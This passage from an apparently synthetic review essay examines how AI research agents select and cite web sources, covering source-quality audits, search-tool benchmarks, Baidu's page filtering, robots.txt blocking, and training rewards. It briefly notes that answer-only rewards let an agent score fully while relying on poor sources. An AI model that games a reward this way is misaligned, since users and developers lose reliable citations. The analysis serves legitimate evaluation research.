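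Newer evaluations haven't closed this gap. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026) defines a good report as one that is well supported by evidence, is consistent across sources, and completes the task. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026) found no benchmark that checks the claim, the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source together. *Verified Misguidance* comes close to doing this for answers to single questions. No equivalent audit appears to exist for full reports from the deep research products of late 2026.

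### Why audits can't show what guidance does

An audit records how a system behaves with its existing instructions. Like the SMeL Test, it doesn't include a comparison without those instructions. Outsiders usually can't see the prompt, let alone remove part of it.

Comparing products doesn't solve this, because they also differ in their search tools and training. Perplexity's better scores in Vykopal and colleagues' audit could come from better instructions, a search tool that filters out bad sites, or citing fewer sources. *Verified Misguidance* found that the provider accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability between models, and suggests that the search infrastructure is responsible. That is plausible, but models from one provider may also share training and hidden instructions for using the search tool, so the figure doesn't show that guidance is useless. The researchers also say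 that they can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of the model.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Search Shapes Conclusions* that estimating what all the available evidence supports is a different task from measuring how a change in search behaviour alters what an agent reads. The second task requires running the search with and without the change. In one test, two fairly small models searched the same set of studies on 200 questions from systematic reviews, with the search tool ranking either the supporting or the opposing studies first. Changing the ranking shifted the average direction of the evidence they read by 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, with no change to their instructions.

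The audits' standards for rating sources are also rough. Vykopal and colleagues mostly gave each site a single rating, whatever the claim. *Verified Misguidance* rated types of source, so an expert's personal blog scores no better than any other blog. Anthropic's testers wanted their agents to cite some personal blogs, and a system that learned to cite them could look worse in such an audit.

### Whether the two kinds of evidence conflict

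Anthropic's account and the audits are compatible, because Anthropic described an improvement over its early agents, while the audits measured how many problems remain in various systems. For example, a prompt that cut the share of poor sources from 60% to 30% would be a large improvement, but an audit would still find many poor sources.

Claude Haiku's 30% rate of unsuitable sources, in data from almost a year after Anthropic's report, shows that the problem persisted in the model's default behaviour. It isn't good evidence that Anthropic's fix failed, because the model was answering under a neutral prompt and not in the Research product, so it presumably didn't have the source rules that Anthropic credits. If anything, the result strengthens the case for trying guidance.

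Researchers could test this directly by running the *Verified Misguidance* questions on the same Claude model with and without Anthropic's published paragraph on sources, plus a padding control. This would be fairly easy because the prompt, questions and scoring code are all public. They would need to score fidelity as well as suitability, in case the model chose better sources but represented them less accurately. They should also have people judge a sample of the sources, so that a good blog could count as a good source.

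That would test the paragraph only on short answers, not on reports or inside a product with several agents. For the product, Anthropic could publish its source-quality scores from before and after the change, if it kept them. Better still, a company could turn off the source rules in a random sample of test runs and have outside evaluators grade the citations without knowing which runs had the rules.

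## Limits set by search tools, access and training

The worked example showed that guidance can't make up for good sources that a system never reaches. Studies that change the search tool, the pages a system can open or the model's training help show how large these losses are. Some of the losses are easier to reduce than they seem.

### How much the search tool matters

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,996 web sources from 12 systems given the same 100 questions. Eight of the systems were language models with web search, three were search tools built for AI systems (Exa, Tavily and Gensee), and one was Google Search. The questions ranged from shopping advice to checking factual claims.

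A language model scored each source from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern the content: relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, a named and qualified author, transparent ownership, the reputation of the domain, and a clear layout. Each content measure counts one and a half times as much as each of the others toward a total out of 100. On 45 pages that two graduate students also graded, the model's scores differed from theirs by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average, depending on the measure.

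GPT-5's sources scored 89.1 and came first on six of the eight measures. The other 11 systems scored between 78.3 (Tavily) and 83.4 (Grok 4.1 Fast), with Google Search at 79.9. GPT-5 did especially well on ownership, domain reputation and factual accuracy, but its sources were slightly less relevant than Google's.

This ranking can't separate the model's choices from those of the search tool, so Jin and colleagues connected two versions of DeepSeek 3.2, with and without reasoning, to the best and worst of the three AI search tools.

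| Model and search tool | Published total | Total recalculated from the eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 |
| Reasoning, Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning, Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 |
| No reasoning, Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 |

The paper concludes that good search can replace reasoning and even outperform it. The second claim rests on a lead of less than 0.2 points. The published DeepSeek totals also don't match the eight scores behind them. The paper's stated weights reproduce GPT-5's 89.1, but applied to the DeepSeek scores, they put the reasoning model with Tavily marginally ahead. The averages are consistent with samples of only about 60 to 80 sources per combination, so the top two are best treated as tied. The corresponding author also works at GenseeAI, which makes the search tool that scored better, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

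Using either Gensee or the reasoning model alone raised the recalculated total by more than six points, but adding Gensee to the reasoning model lowered it by about two. The researchers traced one request for a laptop with several requirements. Tavily's results tended to cover one requirement each. The model without reasoning used those results as they were, while the reasoning model searched again for the missing requirements.

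So the limit set by a weak search tool isn't completely fixed. Telling a model to search again for anything the sources don't cover might recover some of the same loss if the model doesn't do this unprompted, though the experiment didn't test such an instruction. Replacing the tool fixes the search step more directly, but users of commercial research products usually can't choose the search tool.

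The DeepSeek experiment scored the cited sources but not the answers. Across nine systems, those with more accurate sources tended to get more multi-step questions right. However, that comparison counts answers to only 20 questions, while the source scores are averages over all 100.

### Filtering pages before the model reads them

A builder can also remove poor pages before they reach the model, which then doesn't have to remember a rule about them. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, describe such a system at the Chinese search company Baidu. After ranking pages by how much they contribute to an answer, it keeps only those that pass three checks:

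- *Source*: government and company sites pass automatically. Individual authors pass only if they specialise in the subject of the question and have a reliable-looking record.
- *Time*: the information must still apply. This depends on the date of the events described as well as the date of publication.
- *Facts*: the system splits the relevant content into claims and searches for evidence on each. One contradicted or unconfirmed claim is enough to remove the page.

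The time check addresses a problem that a rule like "prefer recent sources" would make worse. One test question was about the identity of Luckin Coffee's spokesperson. A page from August 2026 announced a deal with the skier Eileen Gu, but the news was from 2021. A 2024 page naming the actress Liu Yifei was still correct.

Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of each improvement separately. In the table, net preference is the share of questions on which human judges preferred the new answer minus the share on which they preferred the old one. The judges didn't know which answer was new.

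| Improvement | Change in answers passing an automatic evaluation | Net preference |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the author and subject as well as the type of site | +5.2 points | +2.7% |
| Using the date of the content | +4.1 points | +3.5% |
| Estimating when information expires for each question | +3.0 points | +2.4% |
| Checking individual claims | +3.9 points | +4.2% |

These gains are consistent but modest, and without the starting pass rates it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains. Removing irrelevant passages from the pages produced a net preference of 8.9%, larger than any of the trust checks produced, so some bad answers evidently come from cluttered input rather than bad sources.

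The source check would also pass the marketing blogs that people complain about in research reports, because those blogs are on company sites. The fact check might catch them, but it could also pass a wrong figure that several other sites had copied.

Filtering improves the selection of search results, but it requires extra searches for every page, specially trained models and, for some expiry dates, human review. It can also remove too much, as happened when the Icelandic service was restricted to vetted articles. No prompt can recover a page that the filter has wrongly removed. Guidance could help a model choose between a company's page and a statistical agency's when both pass the filter, but the Baidu tests don't cover this.

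### Sites that turn AI systems away

Good sources may be harder to open than bad ones. Many websites have a robots.txt file that tells automated visitors what they may read, though obeying it is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined these files on about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the files of 3,668 news outlets. Both studies used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

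| | Reputable sites | Low-credibility sites |
|---|---|---|
| Bar at least one AI crawler (May 2025) | 60% | 9% |
| Bar GPTBot, which collects OpenAI's training data (September 2025) | 55% | 4% |
| Bar ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for ChatGPT users (May 2025) | 45% | under 5% |
| Refuse requests from ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler (2025) | 25% | 26% |

Commercial sites are also less likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, among the million most visited sites, 4% of shopping sites barred GPTBot, compared with 9% of education sites and over 14% of news and politics sites.

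For a research system, the third row matters more than the second, because barring a training crawler doesn't stop a model from opening a page during a search. Suppose a search returns six reputable pages and four poor ones, and the system obeys blocking rules that are as common as those against ChatGPT-User. On average, it could open about 3.3 of the reputable pages (6 × 0.55) and at least 3.8 of the poor ones (4 × 0.95). Before the model judged any source, reputable pages would fall from 60% to about 46% of the pages available to it.

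Not every system obeys these rules. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages on their own servers, asked models about them and recorded the requests. Anthropic's fetcher, the program that opens pages for its models, checked robots.txt before almost all of its page requests. The researchers saw no such check from OpenAI's fetcher and none that they could trace to xAI's. Anthropic's systems are therefore more exposed to this imbalance than OpenAI's. The exposure may be smaller than the table suggests, because Anthropic's live fetcher is named Claude-User and a rule that names only ClaudeBot doesn't cover it.

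A site can also refuse a request outright. The last row of the table shows that reputable sites refused ClaudeBot about as often as misinformation sites did, so these refusals may not favour bad sources. But the figures may be out of date. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025.

Access also depends on business deals, since a licence opens a publisher's pages only to the company that pays for it. *Le Monde*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* let in OpenAI's crawlers but block others. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google uses the same setting to control both training and the use of a page in Gemini's answers, so a publisher that refuses training also keeps its pages out of those answers. The same source guidance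 could therefore lead to different citations in different products.

### When the primary source won't open

A rule such as "prefer the primary source" doesn't cover cases where the system can't open that source. The system might cite a news story about the source, drop the claim, or cite the source based only on a search extract. The last option is the most misleading, because the citation appears to follow the rule even though the system never read the source itself.

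Trying a failed page again may not help, even after the page has been repaired. Chen and colleagues made pages return an error and then repaired them. Anthropic's tool sent no new request during the test, which ran for up to about 11 hours, and its answers kept describing the page as broken. OpenAI's tool sent a new request after about 25 minutes, but 70% of its answers still reported the old error.

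Some primary sources also come in forms that the tools can't read. The tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could all read PDFs, but none could read text that a page loads with JavaScript, as many interactive data portals do. OpenAI's tool rejected CSV, XML, Markdown and Word files. xAI's tool read only the first half megabyte of a page, without warning the user. A system may therefore be able to read a blog post that quotes a statistical agency's data file but not the file itself.

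Even when a page opens, the model may get an outdated copy. When the researchers asked about 90 frequently changing homepages, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old, and 7% from copies more than a week old. This could matter for a rule that tells a model to use an agency's latest release.

None of these studies measures paywalls. A paywall could be harder to notice than a refusal, since some sites return a headline and opening paragraphs as if they were the whole page. A model might then assume the missing part supports the claim.

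Guidance can't give a system access to a page it can't open, but adding instructions for what to do next takes almost no effort. The system could look for another copy, such as a company filing on a regulator's site. If it finds none, it could cite the secondary source and state that it couldn't read the original. VeriTrace already includes a step like this.

### Why training may not teach models to use what they know

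Pretraining is one possible explanation for the recognition-use gap. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, usually without labels showing where they were published. A model can learn from one document that a certain tabloid is unreliable, then train on the tabloid's articles with nothing to identify their source. It would learn the tabloid's reputation but get no practice in discounting its articles.

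This remains a hypothesis. Developers could test it by training the same model with and without web addresses. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that FineWeb-Edu, a public training collection, already stores the web address with every extract.

Later training may not correct the problem. Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training favours the behaviour that earned the highest reward. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the usual reward is an F1 score, which measures how closely the answer matches the correct one. An agent that took the right figure for the alternative meat market from a marketing blog would get the same reward as one that took it from the Good Food Institute. Search-R1, the agent in the DeepStress test that ignored disreputable sources, had this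 kind of training.

Some newer rewards also depend on the evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that scoring only the answer misses shortcuts and invented facts, and adds rewards that depend on citations. *STAMP* (2026) points out that even detailed rewards usually apply equally to every step of a search, so they don't show which search or page produced the evidence.

A reward for citations can still ignore the quality of the sources. *SOAR* (2026) calls its method "source-aware", but its reward covers only whether the answer is correct, is properly formatted, and matches the agent's declared evidence source. An agent could earn the full reward by consistently relying on a poor source that happened to be right.

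Training material also affects how well an agent learns to judge sources. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a research agent on Wikipedia and scientific papers, then tested it on live web search. Such material includes few content farms, so training on it does little to teach an agent to avoid them. Adding bad sources might help, but only if relying on them lowered the reward. Even this training run used eight high-end GPUs and 9,064 questions with scoring guides, which is far beyond the means of someone writing a research brief.

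### Training models to act on credibility labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, made an early attempt to train this skill directly. They labelled each retrieved document as high, medium or low in credibility, and fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples whose answers explained how the documents' labels and content led to the conclusion. The table shows the share of correct answers in one test, which used news questions for which three quarters of the documents were fake.

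| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Fine-tuned to use labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 32% | 61% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18% | 21% | 44% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23% | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 43% | 28% | not tested |

Adding labels to the prompt helped most models but made Llama 2 70B worse. Fine-tuning helped much more, although not all of its gain came from learning about credibility. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same questions without labels or explanations, and this version scored 38% with labels in the prompt. On this test, then, practice at answering questions accounts for about 17 of the 23 points that fine-tuning added. Training on the labels mattered much more on questions where some documents were out of date. There, the model trained on them scored 83%, compared with 59% for the version trained without them.

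Pan and colleagues also argue that keeping low-credibility documents and labeling them is better than discarding them, which would be a reason not to use filters like Baidu's. But they compared their fine-tuned model with ordinary models that worked without those documents, so the difference could come from the fine-tuning. The labels in the news test were also always right, because the researchers knew which articles were fake, whereas a research system would have to produce its own labels.

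In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (September 2026), Su, Yang and Zhang gave models claims to check, with evidence labelled as coming from high-trust or low-trust sources. They then swapped the labels and left the evidence unchanged. In their view, the swap should change the model's confidence and how readily it searches further, but not its verdict.

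Confidence and the inclination to search nearly always moved in the intended direction, but some verdicts also changed. The verdict changed in 10.5% of Qwen3-8B's confident answers. Reinforcement learning raised that share to 15%, even though trust was not part of the reward. Most changes were between a verdict and "not enough information". Outright reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%.

This complicates the idea that rewarding answers teaches models to ignore sources. Every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, so the trust labels helped predict the reward. Models may learn to use source quality only when it predicts success in training. If so, the choice of training examples could matter as much as the reward.

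Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, once with the labels swapped, while keeping the correct verdict the same, which doubles the number of practice attempts. The training reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% in a 4B model and had no detectable effect in the 8B model. The 2024 work had almost the opposite aim, since it trained models to let labels influence their answers. Ignoring labels makes sense if they are often wrong or easy to manipulate, but it discards useful information when the labels are accurate and the evidence can't be checked.

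The study also tested guidance on top of training. A prompt explained how to use the labels and advised models to ask for more evidence, rather than commit to a verdict, when only low-trust sources were available. This prompt increased the share of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the trained 4B model, the share rose from 8.9% to 20%, and changes to or from "not enough information" accounted for all but 1.4 points of that 20%.

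The models were largely doing what the prompt advised, although Su and colleagues count the result as a failure of prompting. Guidance still had a strong effect after training. Whether that effect was good depends on whether a system should withhold a verdict when its sources are weak.
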